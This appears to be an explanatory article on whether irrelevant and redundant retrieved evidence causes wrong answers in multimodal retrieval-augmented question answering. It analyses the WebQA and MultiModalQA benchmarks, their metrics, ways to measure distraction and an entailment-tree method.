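# Irrelevant and redundant retrieved evidence as a cause of wrong answers in language models that read text, tables and images

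## How a model answers a question from retrieved text, tables and images

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, and people now use such models to answer questions. What a model learnt in training may be out of date, and it seldom covers private material such as a company's own files. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search component searches a collection of documents for material relevant to the question, the system copies the results into the model's input, and the model uses them to write its answer. The collection may hold photographs, charts and tables as well as prose.

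Most of what a search retrieves is unnecessary. A question about a film may need one row of a table, but the model receives the whole table, ten passages and many images. Researchers disagree about how much harm the extra material does, and some doubt that it causes wrong answers at all, since it may only be present when something else causes them.

### From question to answer

The usual notation, as *Vis-Poison* (2026) gives it, takes one line:

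$$Z_k = R(q, D), \qquad \hat{a} = M(q, Z_k)$$

Here $q$ is the question and $D$ is the collection. The retriever $R$ returns $Z_k$, the $k$ items that score highest for the question. The reader $M$, which many papers call the generator, receives the question and all of $Z_k$ and produces the answer $\hat{a}$. The notation does not distinguish the items the answer depends on from the rest.

*FATHOMS-RAG* (2025) describes a simple retrieval system and presents it as representative. Software splits every page into overlapping chunks of text and converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It converts the question in the same way. The retriever picks the chunks whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the question's, and the system pastes them into the model's input. This system discards pictures and tables when it loads the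 documents, and models that used it confidently made up answers to questions about figures and tables.

A retriever of this kind scores each item separately, but the reader receives them all together. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) stress this mismatch in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*. No step checks whether the items together are enough to answer the question, or whether some of them repeat each other.

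Some systems therefore add a reranker, a model that reorders or filters the items before the reader sees them. One example is Solar, which Yu, Fu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Unified Language Representation for Question Answering over Text, Tables, and Images*. Its retriever encodes the question and each item separately and scores the item by the dot product of the two vectors, which is fast enough for a large collection. The reranker then takes the 30 highest-scoring items and processes each one together with the question, so that every word in one can affect the weight of every word in the other. This gives a more accurate score, and the ten best items go to the reader. A system can also shorten the items themselves, which is called evidence compression.

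According to *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), standard toolkits such as LangChain and LlamaIndex do not filter the retrieved set by default, and at the usual depth of 10 to 50 chunks the retrieved text is ten to a hundred or more times as long as the question. A reranker cannot recover what the retriever missed. A reranker improved on plain retrieval in *Efficient Table Retrieval and Understanding with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), where the retriever alone had a success rate of around 55 percent for the top result, levelling off near 62.5 percent for the top ten.

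### A question that needs several sources

*MULTIMODALQA* (Talmor, Yoran and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark of questions over Wikipedia tables, passages and pictures. In one example, the model must say which of two films featuring the actor Ben Piazza came out earlier, the one in which Sylvester Stallone's son appeared or the one whose poster shows half of a woman's face.

A passage about Sage Stallone identifies one film as *Rocky V*, in which he made his debut beside his father. The posters identify the other as *Tell Me That You Love Me, Junie Moon*. Neither the passage nor the posters show which film came first, so the reader must find both titles in the table of Piazza's films and compare their years, 1990 and 1970. The answer is *Junie Moon*, the earlier film.

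This is a multi-hop question, meaning that its answer requires combining two or more pieces of evidence, called its gold evidence. *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures of retrieval that can give different results on such questions. Recall counts a success when the set of retrieved sources, $R_q$, contains at least one source from the gold set, $S_q$, so that $S_q \cap R_q \neq \varnothing$. Completeness requires every gold source to be retrieved, $S_q \subseteq R_q$. A retriever that returned Piazza's filmography but missed the poster would succeed on recall but fail on completeness, and the model would have to guess the answer.

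How hard it is to retrieve all the evidence depends on how the question is worded. A simple comparison question names both things to compare, and a text search usually finds them. In a bridge question, the reader learns the name of the second thing only after finding the first. Jonah and colleagues used a baseline retriever that returned three chunks per question, and it found all the gold evidence for 22 percent of 50 bridge questions from HotpotQA, a text-only benchmark. The Piazza question compares two films without giving either title, so it needs a bridge step for each.

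### How tables and pictures reach the reader

A language model takes its input as a sequence, and a table has to become one. The common method is to linearise it, that is, to write it out as running text, row by row, with the column name before each cell. The two rows that the Piazza question needs come out like this:

- Row 4: year is 1970; title is Tell Me That You Love Me, Junie Moon; role is Jesse.
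- Row 8: year is 1990; title is Rocky V; role is Doctor.

The row numbers come from the nine-row extract that Talmor and colleagues print; the actual table is longer. The conversion preserves the table's content, and Yu and colleagues maintain that it loses nothing, since the table could be rebuilt from the text. But it removes the columns. A person can find a year by scanning down a column, whereas in the linearised table each year appears among the details of its own film. Some systems avoid the conversion and give the model an image of the table instead.

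One way to handle pictures is to have a captioning model describe each one in words, so that the reader model handles only text. Solar uses one model to write a general description of the scene and another to list individual objects with their attributes. The captioning model usually isn't given the question, so it can leave out a detail needed for the answer. "Film poster with a woman's face" would be a fair caption for the *Junie Moon* poster, but it wouldn't help here because the question depends on the poster showing *half* a face. Longer captions are more likely to include the right detail, but they also add more irrelevant text. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *An Entailment Tree Generation Approach for Multimodal Multi-Hop Question Answering*, instead break the question into smaller ones first, then put those to a model that can process the picture.

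The other route is to pass the image itself to a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. MuRAG, an earlier system that Yu and colleagues compared with their own, cuts an image into patches, turns each patch into a vector, and feeds these vectors to the model in the same sequence as the words. The image must first be found, and *Vis-Poison* lists the two common ways to do this. One is to search the captions, and the other is to represent images and questions as vectors in a shared space and look for the images closest to the question. A system may therefore find an image through its caption and still give the model the image itself.

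Jonah and colleagues tested how much the choice of route matters. They wrote 35 questions about figures on scientific pages and used a program to check that no caption contained the answers. Systems limited to text got none right. With picture input, the four inexpensive models in the test got only two to four right, because either the search returned the wrong figure or the model misread the right one.

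Input format affects accuracy even when the answer is in text or tables. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same long documents as extracted text and as page images, and asked only questions answerable from text and tables. All three models scored four to seven percentage points higher with the page images. Each input contained only one document, so distraction by other documents cannot explain the gap.

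### Gold evidence and the rest

Extra evidence is everything the reader receives beyond the gold evidence. A distractor is a retrieved item that does not help answer the question. Redundant evidence is either an unneeded part of a relevant item or a repeat of something already in the input. The table below sorts the Piazza material this way. Its last two entries are additions to the original example that complete the set.

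| Item | Use for the question | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Table row: 1970, *Tell Me That You Love Me, Junie Moon*, Jesse | Year of the film with the poster | Gold |
| Table row: 1990, *Rocky V*, Doctor | Year of the film with Stallone's son | Gold |
| Passage on Sage Stallone, the sentence about his debut | Identifies *Rocky V* | Gold |
| Poster of *Junie Moon* | Identifies the other film | Gold |
| The seven other printed rows (1957, 1959, 1962, 1972, 1985, 1988, 1991) | None | Redundant |
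| Rest of the Sage Stallone passage (his character's name, his lesser films) | None | Redundant |
| Posters of other films in the table | None | Hard negative |
| Passages on the films *La liceale*, *Steal This Movie!* and *Pierino contro tutti* | None | Hard negative |
| A passage on the Toledo War, gold evidence for another question in the benchmark | None | Random distractor |
| A second copy of the Sage Stallone passage | None | Redundant (repeat) |

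A hard negative is a distractor chosen because it closely resembles the gold evidence in topic or appearance, while a random distractor is chosen without regard to the question's topic. These labels describe how an item was picked, and they can overstate how closely it resembles the gold evidence. The three film passages count as hard negatives because Talmor and colleagues took the passages that a retriever scored highest against the question. To a human reader, however, two Italian comedies and a film about the activist Abbie Hoffman are weak distractors for a question about Ben Piazza. The posters are closer to the gold evidence. For some question types Talmor and colleagues drew the extra pictures at random, but only from the things named in the same table, so the *Junie Moon* poster appears among posters of other Piazza films.

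Luo and colleagues explain why an experiment must separate hard negatives, which are look-alike documents, from random distractors. If accuracy falls after a researcher adds four look-alike documents, the cause may be the likeness or just the added length. They therefore used hard negatives from other questions as each question's random distractors, so that the two sets match closely in length and origin and differ mainly in topic. They also screened the hard negatives for the answer, since a document that contains it is additional gold evidence.

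### Three things that go by the name of noise

Papers often call all of this "noise", a word that covers at least three things that can go wrong in different ways.

"Distractor" most commonly means an irrelevant item. Suppose the reader takes the poster of *The Outside Man* (1972) for the one with half a face. It then compares 1972 with 1990 and wrongly answers *The Outside Man*. If it picks *Guilty by Suspicion* (1991) instead, *Rocky V* becomes the earlier film and the answer is wrong again. Every mistake about the poster produces a wrong answer, but many mistakes about Stallone's son do not. Only three of the nine printed films came out before 1970, so a reader that confused *Rocky V* with *Mask* (1985) would still answer *Junie Moon*. A correct final answer is therefore weak evidence that the distractors had no effect.

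An unneeded part of a relevant item is harder to remove, because a filter that works on whole items cannot drop the 1957 row and keep the 1970 one. Since the question contains the word "earlier" and the table lists years, a careless reader may pick the top row and answer *A Dangerous Age*. Reading a year from the neighbouring row by mistake would not change the answer here, because the two films being compared are twenty years apart.

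The search may also return repeated information, such as two copies of the Sage Stallone passage along with an article on *Rocky V*. That title would then occur many times in the input and *Junie Moon* hardly at all. If the reader treats frequency as a sign of importance, it will answer *Rocky V*, even though the added text is neither false nor irrelevant. It is uncertain whether readers behave like this. Ross and colleagues used invented events, so that models could not answer from memory, and supplied up to five copies of a document that supported the right answer. Neither exact copies nor paraphrases changed correctness significantly, while documents of different genres, such as news stories and blog posts, raised it by 17 to 47 percent. However, every copy in that experiment favoured the right answer, so the result does not show what happens when the copies favour the wrong film, as in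 the Piazza case.

False evidence and evidence planted by an attacker are related problems that need separate treatment. False evidence, such as a page that dates *Junie Moon* to 1995, can lead a reader to a wrong answer even when the reader uses it correctly. *NOVA* (2026) classes such evidence as "counterfactual", and *Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025) classes it as factual error. Planted evidence, the subject of *Vis-Poison*, is a security problem because the attacker designs it so that the retriever will find it and the reader will rely on it.

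Researchers hold three competing views of extra evidence. Zhang and colleagues argue that redundant and irrelevant material misleads the model into wrong answers, so a system should remove it before the model reads anything. Others think that missing or lost evidence does more harm, and can cite Jonah and colleagues, who raised accuracy by fetching passages that the first search had missed but got no consistent gain from restating those already found. A third view is that the fault lies in how the model reads. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) traces the fault to particular attention heads (the components that determine how much each part of the input counts), which shift towards irrelevant text and then contribute less to the right answer.

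## How WebQA and MultiModalQA test for distraction, and what their scores can show

Much of the evidence on these three views comes from two 2021 benchmarks, WebQA and MultiModalQA. Every question comes with its gold evidence and a larger number of distractors, with each source labeled as one or the other. But the scores that papers usually quote are a poor test of whether extra evidence causes wrong answers, because they fall in much the same way whether a distractor misleads the reader model or the system fails to pick a gold source.

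### WebQA: one or two sources out of about forty

*WebQA* (Chang, Narang and colleagues, 2021) is designed to imitate a web search. Each candidate source is either a short text snippet or a picture with a description. The benchmark has about 47,000 questions. Half are image questions, answered from one or two pictures, and half are text questions, answered from snippets.

For the image half of WebQA, crowdworkers (people paid per task online) saw six related pictures and wrote three questions with answers. Each question had to rest on one or two of the pictures, and at least one of the three had to need two. Workers had to avoid questions that a text search could easily answer. Each picture came with a Wikipedia description, because a photograph of a festival rarely shows the festival's name, but the answer had to come from the picture itself. For the text half, workers saw four snippets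 on similar subjects and wrote questions that combined at least two.

Chang and colleagues then added hard negatives. For image questions, they took Wikipedia passages that matched noun phrases in the question, and used Bing's search tools to find pictures with similar descriptions and pictures that looked alike. For text questions, they kept the passages that shared the most words with the question but did not mention the answer, and took pictures from the same Wikipedia pages.

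Bing's blog post *Introducing WebQA*, by the same team, gives the example question "What color is the belly of a green tree frog?" The answer, white, comes from a picture. The distractors include yellow, brown and blue frogs, related species such as the European tree frog, and text about other parts of a frog's body. None of the snippets contains the answer.

| Average per question | Image questions | Text questions |
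|---|---|---|
| Gold sources | 1.4 pictures | 2.0 snippets |
| Distractor snippets | 15.3 | 14.6 |
| Distractor pictures | 15.9 | 11.6 |
| All candidates | 32.6 | 28.2 |

Chang and colleagues put the number of candidates at about 40, although their own averages add up to 33 and 28. Either way, more than nine in ten candidates are distractors. But the distractors are short. Judging by the average lengths of snippets and descriptions, they total about 700 or 800 words per question, so WebQA mostly tests whether a system can choose among similar candidates and hardly tests whether it can handle a long input.

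Distractors in WebQA are easier to rule out than they appear, because no question needs both a picture and a separate snippet. Every snippet offered with an image question is therefore a distractor, as is every picture offered with a text question. A system that can identify the question type can discard between 44 and 49 percent of the distractors without examining them, and Chang and colleagues report that a small text classifier identifies the type almost perfectly. This shortcut isn't available in an ordinary search, where nobody knows beforehand that all the pictures are useless.

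### MultiModalQA: a table, ten paragraphs and a set of pictures

Talmor and colleagues started from Wikipedia tables with 10 to 25 rows and at least three associated pictures. They linked each table to passages from existing question-answering datasets and to pictures of the things it names. A program then wrote the questions. It began with simple ones that a single passage, table or picture can answer, and joined them with three operations:

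- Compose replaces a name in one question with another question that has that name as its answer. "Where was Barack Obama born?" becomes "Where was the 44th president of the USA born?"
- Intersect asks for whatever answers two questions at once.
- Compare asks which of two answers is earlier, later, larger or smaller according to a column of the table.

These operations gave 16 templates, including the four kinds of simple question. Crowdworkers rewrote the program's stiff wording as ordinary English, producing 29,918 questions at an average cost of 33 cents each.

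In MultiModalQA, the model receives the whole table, exactly ten paragraphs and the pictures. One or two of the paragraphs are gold, and the rest are the retriever's hard negatives. Talmor and colleagues excluded from these negatives any passage that came from the gold article or contained the exact answer. A question about a single picture comes with up to 15 other pictures linked to the same table.

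MultiModalQA contains plenty of redundant evidence in the form of unneeded table rows, but almost no repeated evidence, because excluding the gold article from the distractors also excludes its other paragraphs. WebQA's rule that distractors cannot mention the answer has a similar effect, so neither benchmark can show what happens when a search returns the same fact five times.

For some questions, the line between gold and distractor is unclear. Finding which bush warbler in Thailand has an orange stripe above its eye, for example, requires looking at every bird in the list, and Talmor and colleagues added no further pictures to such questions. The birds without a stripe could count as distractors, or as evidence the reader needs in order to rule out wrong answers. Questions that involve a list of pictures make up about 16 percent of the benchmark, according to Talmor and colleagues' breakdown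 of the templates.

In that breakdown, the template for the Ben Piazza question, which joins text, table and picture, accounts for only 0.8 percent of questions. Nearly two thirds need only one kind of source: 31.0 percent need text, 18.3 percent the table, 8.9 percent a single picture and 6.1 percent a list of pictures.

### How the benchmarks score an answer

WebQA scores the choice of sources and the answer separately. If $C$ is the set of sources the system chose and $G$ is the gold set, then

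$$P = \frac{|C \cap G|}{|C|}, \qquad R = \frac{|C \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision $P$ is the share of chosen sources that are gold, recall $R$ is the share of gold sources that the system chose, and source F1 is their harmonic mean. If a system picks the right frog picture and one wrong one, precision is 1/2, recall is 1, and F1 is 2/3. If a question has two gold snippets and the system picks only one of them, precision is 1, recall is 1/2, and F1 is again 2/3. An added distractor and a missing piece of evidence can therefore give the same F1, although researchers who study extra evidence disagree about which of the two does the damage.

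The score for the answer is the product of fluency and accuracy, averaged over all test questions. Fluency compares the answer $c$ with a set $R$ of full-sentence answers written by people:

$$\mathrm{FL}(c, R) = \max_{r \in R}\ \min\left(1,\ \frac{\mathrm{BARTScore}(r, c)}{\mathrm{BARTScore}(r, r)}\right)$$

BARTScore is a language model's estimate of how probable one sentence is as a restatement of another. Dividing by the score of the reference sentence against itself puts the result on a scale that ends at 1. Accuracy looks only at keywords. With $K$ as the correct keywords and $D$ as the set of possible answers for that type of question,

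$$\mathrm{Acc}(c, K) = \begin{cases} F_1(c \cap D,\ K \cap D) & \text{colour, shape, number and yes/no questions} \\ \mathrm{Recall}(c, K) & \text{all other questions} \end{cases}$$

In the frog example, $K$ = {white}. Assuming a fluency of 0.6 for every answer, "The belly is white" has an accuracy of 1 and scores 0.6. A reader that also looks at a distractor picture of a yellow frog may write "The belly is white and yellow". The colours in that answer are {white, yellow}, so precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and accuracy is 2/3. The score falls by a third, to 0.4. If the reader wrote only "yellow", it would score 0.

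But the benchmark asks for full sentences, and a full sentence would probably name the species. "The belly of a green tree frog is white" contains two colour words. The formula as printed counts green as part of the answer, so this correct sentence gets an accuracy of 2/3, the same as the short answer with a wrong colour. Adding yellow lowers the accuracy to 1/2. An accuracy of 2/3 therefore doesn't prove that the reader was distracted.

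Only about 19 percent of WebQA's test questions use the F1 branch of the accuracy score. The rest, including all the text questions, use recall, so their accuracy score does not fall when an answer adds a wrong item to the right one. For example, one question asks at which of two festivals, an Oktoberfest in Austria or the Tanabata festival in Hiratsuka, a castle is visible in the background. An answer that named both would contain every correct keyword. Chang and colleagues accept this because they expect the fluency score to penalize a model that lists guesses, but they acknowledge that their metric does not solve the problem of scoring free text.

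MultiModalQA's answers are much shorter, about two words on average, and its metrics are exact match and F1 over words. Exact match is 1 if the answer is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. For an answer with the words $p$ and a reference with the words $g$,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|p \cap g|}{|p| + |g|}$$

If the reference is "Christina Aguilera" and the reader writes "Aguilera", exact match is 0 and F1 is 2/3, even though the answer is correct. If the reference is a list, the metric first pairs each predicted item with its closest match. A reader that gives three correct films and adds a fourth from the wrong row gets an exact match of 0 and an F1 of 3/4. This is a fair penalty for distraction, but only 7.4 percent of the questions have list answers.

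### What the original models scored

Chang and colleagues tested two kinds of model. VLP is pre-trained on pictures and text, and they trained it further on WebQA. PICa converts pictures into text and gives it to GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, along with a few solved examples. In the table, "Gold only" means that the reader receives only the gold evidence. All scores are out of 100.

| Reader | Sources it received | Source F1 | Fluency | Accuracy | Combined |
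|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP | None | – | 34.9 | 22.2 | 13.4 |
| VLP | Its own choice from the whole collection | 24.0 | 36.1 | 27.2 | 16.1 |
| VLP | Its own choice from the question's candidates | 68.9 | 42.6 | 36.7 | 22.6 |
| VLP | Gold only | – | 44.6 | 40.4 | 24.5 |
| PICa | None | – | 47.6 | 43.4 | 28.8 |
| PICa | Gold only | – | 57.1 | 61.6 | 40.1 |
| People | Gold only | 90.5 (when choosing) | 55.1 | 94.3 | 52.4 |

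VLP scored 22.6 when it chose its sources, imperfectly, from a set in which more than nine in ten were distractors, and 24.5 when it had perfect sources. Because of how the test worked, this gap of only 1.9 points does not show that distractors did little harm.

A separately trained copy of VLP went through the candidates one at a time, estimated how likely each was to be gold, and passed those above a threshold of 0.2 to the reader. The 1.9 points therefore measure how much the selector's mistakes lowered the score. These mistakes include both distractors it let through and gold sources it left out, in unknown proportions. The result doesn't show how the reader would perform if given all thirty or forty candidates at once.

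VLP also did too poorly on image questions for the gap to mean much there. Its keyword accuracy on colour questions was 2.8 with gold sources and 3.9 with the question alone. On yes/no questions it was 17.2 with gold sources and 16.1 without them. On text questions, gold sources raised accuracy from 18.1 to 50.4. A model that gains nothing from the right picture cannot lose much when that picture is missing or appears beside a wrong one. If the image questions contribute nothing to the 1.9-point gap, the gap on text questions alone would be about 3.5 points. Chang and colleagues attribute the poor image results partly to their test set, which they designed so that guessing the most common training answers would not help.

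The errors they print do not show distractors causing wrong answers either. When asked how many years after the first jet airliner's flight Boeing released the 727, the model answered "727", a number it copied from a snippet needed for the question. When asked how doctors diagnose a certain brain condition, it answered with a phrase about swelling from the snippet that defines the condition, although the method was in the next snippet. Both wrong answers came from unneeded parts of gold sources, which source F1 does not measure because it scores whole items. The supplement by Chang and colleagues also includes a colour error, in which the model called the blue dome of the Royal Mosque in Isfahan white. They suggest that the model either used the wrong part of the picture or could not match colours to words.

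People's combined score of 52.4 is the realistic ceiling, since two people rarely phrase an answer identically. The combined score can overstate how well a model does. The *RAMQA* system (Bai, Grant and Wang, 2025) came close to the human score, with 48.1, because its higher fluency (64.1 against people's 55.1) made up for much of its far lower keyword accuracy (66.6 against 94.3).

On MultiModalQA, the best model from Talmor and colleagues reached an F1 of 55.9 overall and 51.7 on questions that combine modalities. People reached 91.2 and 90.1. When the team checked human answers to 145 questions by hand, 94.5 percent were right, 0.7 percent belonged to faulty questions and 4.8 percent, about seven answers, were human errors. The team attributed these to fatigue from the length of the material, which is a small sign that unneeded material can cause human errors too.

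Talmor and colleagues' model answers a combined question in two hops, or steps. In the Piazza example, it might first identify the film with Stallone's son and then use the table. The final F1 was 63.9 when the first hop was right and 37.4 when it was wrong. They conclude that the model relies on its first answer. The 26.5-point difference supports this, though questions with a hard first hop may also have a harder second hop. The score doesn't show why the first hop went wrong, because it is the same whether the model took the wrong poster or misread the right one.

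An F1 of 37.4 after a wrong first step is also surprisingly high. On comparison questions, the model's F1 was higher for the final answer (61.1) than for the first hop (55.7). When a question offers two candidates, as the Piazza question does, the model can guess the right one.

This model's text component also read each paragraph separately and kept the one that seemed most likely to contain the answer. Its image component worked the same way. The original results on both benchmarks therefore come from models that could choose a wrong item but could not mix up two items by reading them together. Systems that give the reader everything at once can make both mistakes.

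### Three ways to measure the harm

Let $A(\cdot)$ be the accuracy of one reader on a fixed set of questions, $G$ the gold evidence, $E$ some extra evidence, and $Z$ the evidence that the search and selection steps return.

The gap to the gold-only setting, $A(G) - A(Z)$, is the easiest to obtain because most papers report both numbers. It includes the effect of every error made before the reader model runs, including failures to retrieve gold evidence.

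The paired accuracy difference is $A(G) - A(G \cup E)$. The reader answers the same questions twice, once with only the gold evidence $G$ and once with the extra evidence $E$ added, so missing evidence cannot explain the difference. This is a net figure, because extra evidence can also turn a wrong answer into a right one.

The distraction rate is the share of questions that a model answers correctly without the extra evidence but wrongly with it. It leaves out answers that the extra evidence corrects. In *MoGround*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculate this share only among the questions that the model answered correctly without the extra evidence. Their version is the most useful because only those answers can change from right to wrong.

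An invented set of 100 questions shows how far the three can differ.

| | Right with extra evidence | Wrong with extra evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 60 | 15 |
| Wrong without it | 10 | 15 |

Accuracy is 75 percent without the extra evidence and 70 percent with it, a paired difference of five points. The distraction rate is 15 out of 75, or 20 percent. Suppose that in normal use the search also misses some of the gold evidence and accuracy drops to 58 percent. The gap to the gold-only setting is then 17 points, of which the extra evidence explains five. All three figures are accurate, so someone could make distraction look severe by quoting the 20 percent or the 17 points, or play it down by quoting the five.

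Zhou and colleagues measured the distraction rate by giving seven openly available vision-language models multiple-choice questions that only a picture could answer, first with the picture alone and then with an added caption that did not contain the answer. Between 3.4 and 13.6 percent of the answers that had been right became wrong. Some wrong answers also became right, so they warn against reading the rate as a drop in accuracy. Each model's answer was the option with the highest probability, so chance played no part in these changes. When a model instead picks its words at random from the likely ones, some answers will change between two runs on identical input, and a study has to subtract those changes. The rates are also hard to compare between models, because each covers only the questions that the model got right from the picture alone. The weakest model got 46 percent right and the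 strongest 88 percent, and the questions the weakest got right are presumably the easy ones.

The original WebQA results provide only one of the three measures, the 1.9-point gap to the gold-only setting given above. The MultiModalQA results provide none of them, because Talmor and colleagues gave no gold-only result. Both benchmarks mark the gold evidence, though, so anyone can run a current reader on the gold sources alone and again with the distractors added, then calculate both the paired difference and the distraction rate.

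Counting the answers a reader loses to distraction requires decisions that the benchmarks leave open. A WebQA score is a fraction, so a researcher must first decide what counts as a right answer, for example whether the reader that wrote "white and yellow" lost the answer or kept it. Exact match on MultiModalQA gives a yes or no, but it would record a loss if the reader wrote "Christina Aguilera" the first time and "Aguilera" the second. The questions about lists of pictures have no obvious gold-only version. Bai and colleagues add that the answers to MultiModalQA's test questions are not public, so any count of individual answers has to use the 2,441 development questions.

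### Questions that do not test what they appear to test

Talmor and colleagues checked 50 of their combined questions by hand and judged that 92 percent needed several steps. In 6 percent, the distractors were too weak, as when a question asks "what year" and only one year appears in the material. In 2 percent, part of the question was unnecessary, such as a long description of a television show starring Donald Trump when the material contains only one. They call this "redundant evidence", but the excess is in the question's wording, not in the sources. The 6 percent represents only three questions, so the true share of weak distractors could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 16 percent.

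The templates may be a bigger weakness. Chang and colleagues object that once a system has recognised the template, it only has to fill in the blanks, and that real users do not write questions this way. Talmor and colleagues' results give the first objection some support, since their classifier identified the right template for 91.5 percent of the test questions. A system that has identified a question as being about the table can ignore ten paragraphs and every picture, so it avoids the distractors without judging any of them.

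Neither benchmark has many questions that require long chains of evidence. Distractors might do the most harm in such questions, because each extra step is another chance to pick the wrong item. WebQA's image questions use at most two pictures by design, and its text questions need two snippets on average. Only 44 percent of the image questions need more than one source, compared with 99 percent of the text questions. In MultiModalQA, only the 0.8 percent of questions mentioned above join three kinds of source.

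Later studies often use an even smaller part of MultiModalQA. Bai and colleagues, following the earlier MuRAG, left out tables and kept only the development set's 721 text-only and 371 image-only questions. These make up less than half of the set and cover two of the benchmark's sixteen templates, neither of which combines modalities or uses tables. Scores on this subset are often reported simply as MultiModalQA scores, but they don't measure how models handle redundant table rows, the kind of extra evidence that the full benchmark supplies most reliably. Bai and colleagues also assume that the gold evidence is always among the candidates, as is normal for WebQA and MultiModalQA, so their results cannot show how often missing evidence would cause wrong answers.

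The most serious criticism of MultiModalQA is that models can answer many of its questions without the evidence, as Kim, Kim and Kim (2024) argue in *FCMR*. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024, the questions that combine text, table and picture, but removed the pictures. Its answers exactly matched the reference on 43.4 percent of the questions, against 63.4 percent with the pictures. Picking a word at random from the material would have scored 0.0. Kim and colleagues attribute the result to contamination, arguing that GPT-4o already knew what the pictures showed because models train on Wikipedia, the source of MultiModalQA.

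Contamination is likely in general, but this experiment does not establish it. All these questions ask which of two things is earlier or larger, and the text and the table are enough to identify one of the two. Without any posters, a reader of the Piazza question can still find out that Stallone's son appeared in *Rocky V*. A model that always answered with the film it could identify would be right about half the time, assuming that each option is correct equally often. A model that remembers nothing about film posters could therefore score 43.4 percent, so a random word was too weak a baseline for these questions.

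Kim and colleagues repeated the test on the hardest level of FCMR, their own benchmark of company reports, tables and charts. GPT-4o scored 14.7 percent without the charts and 24.4 percent with them, where chance is 12.3 percent. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that FCMR is largely free of contamination. But FCMR asks which of three statements are true, which allows eight possible answers, so a model can't guess as easily as it can between two films. The difference between the two benchmarks is therefore consistent with either memorization or guessing.

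A run with no evidence would better separate memory from guessing, and WebQA includes one. GPT-3 scored 28.8 from the questions alone, more than VLP scored with perfect sources. On text questions, GPT-3's keyword accuracy was 42.8 without sources and 74.8 with them. On the choice questions it was 70.1 either way, but this still doesn't show whether GPT-3 remembered the answers or guessed them, because those questions name the options.

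Which of the two is responsible matters little for measuring distraction. A model that can produce the answer without reading will tend to do so whether the input holds the gold evidence alone or with thirty distractors. Such questions bring the paired difference closer to zero. They also lower the distraction rate, because they count among the questions answered correctly at the start and their answers seldom become wrong. Both benchmarks have been public since 2021, so the training data of recent models may include the questions as well as the Wikipedia pages behind them. Anyone who uses either benchmark to test a current model for distraction should first run the model on the questions without any evidence and exclude those it answers correctly.

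## The view that extra evidence misleads the model and should be cut first

By 2024, most systems for WebQA and MultiModalQA turned every picture and table into text and gave the text to a language model. Zhang and colleagues kept that approach but objected to converting everything indiscriminately. A general caption describes whatever a picture contains and a linearised table includes every row, so most of the resulting text has nothing to do with the question. They hold that this irrelevant text inevitably lowers accuracy by misleading the model. In their view, a system should first identify the few facts the question depends on and give only those to the model that writes the answer.

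One example is a question from MultiModalQA. One step is to find a racetrack, apparently Churchill Downs in Kentucky, which requires only the fifth row of the table. Another step uses a picture, where the only useful detail is a racing brown horse. The usual conversion also gives the model all the other rows and a description of everything else in the picture.

Zhang and colleagues also object that the usual systems ignore the logical connections between the few useful facts, so nobody can see at which step an answer went wrong. Their method therefore removes text and splits the question into explicit steps. Either change could raise accuracy, which makes the results harder to interpret.

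### From a question to a tree of facts

The steps below use the question about the two Ben Piazza films, one with Sylvester Stallone's son and one with half a woman's face on its poster. The wording of the sub-questions and facts is illustrative, not taken from the system's output.

1. A retriever picks sources, searching text descriptions in place of the pictures, as Solar does.
2. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, reads the question with the retrieved sources and writes a sub-question for each source. For one poster it might ask what the poster of *Tell Me That You Love Me, Junie Moon* shows.
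3. For a picture, GPT-3.5 breaks the sub-question into smaller ones, such as "How much of the woman's face is visible?", and a vision-language model called LLaVA-1.5 answers them from the image itself. For a table, GPT-3.5 answers the sub-question from the linearised text.
4. GPT-3.5 rewrites each sub-question and its answer as a short statement and stores it in a "fact base". The rest of the picture or table goes no further.
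5. GPT-3.5 arranges the facts in an entailment tree, a diagram of which facts together support which conclusion.
6. A smaller trained model selects facts and writes an answer, and GPT-3.5 uses both to draw a better tree.

For the Piazza question the tree would have three steps:

- *Rocky V* features Stallone's son, and *Rocky V* came out in 1990. Therefore the film with Stallone's son came out in 1990.
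- The *Junie Moon* poster shows half a face, and *Junie Moon* came out in 1970. Therefore the film with that poster came out in 1970.
- These two conclusions together give the answer, *Junie Moon*.

The tree is a tuple $T = (h, L, E, S)$, where $h$ is the hypothesis to explain, $L$ the leaves, $E$ the intermediate conclusions and $S$ the list of steps. The leaves come from the fact base, and GPT-3.5 writes the intermediate conclusions. Earlier work on entailment trees included the answer in the input. The answer is unknown at test time, so Zhang and colleagues use the question as $h$, with a placeholder for the answer.

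On text alone, existing methods had produced a fully correct tree of this kind in only 2.9 percent of cases when they had to search a full collection of facts. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask GPT-3.5 for the bare structure first and then have it fill in the intermediate conclusions.

The smaller model is a version of T5, a text model from Google, with two output branches. One branch selects facts and the other writes the answer, and training minimises the sum of their errors, $L = L_{frg} + L_{qa}$. A mixture of experts, which is a set of small networks, sits between the shared input stage and the branches. A gate picks two of these networks for each word or part of a word. Some of the networks serve one branch and some serve both, so the branches can share what they learn. The cut is very strict, because the answering branch receives only the question and the tree, and no retrieved passage,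 table or caption.

The selected facts, labelled as potentially relevant, and the draft answer, labelled as potentially correct, then go back to GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 generates a new tree, and the small model trains again on that tree. Zhang and colleagues stop after two rounds because further rounds brought no improvement.

They describe the correction inconsistently. Their definition of the training error takes the facts in GPT-3.5's own tree as correct, which would teach the small model to reproduce the trees it is supposed to correct. Elsewhere they say the correct facts come from the benchmark's evidence labels, which would make the correction a real check on GPT-3.5's trees.

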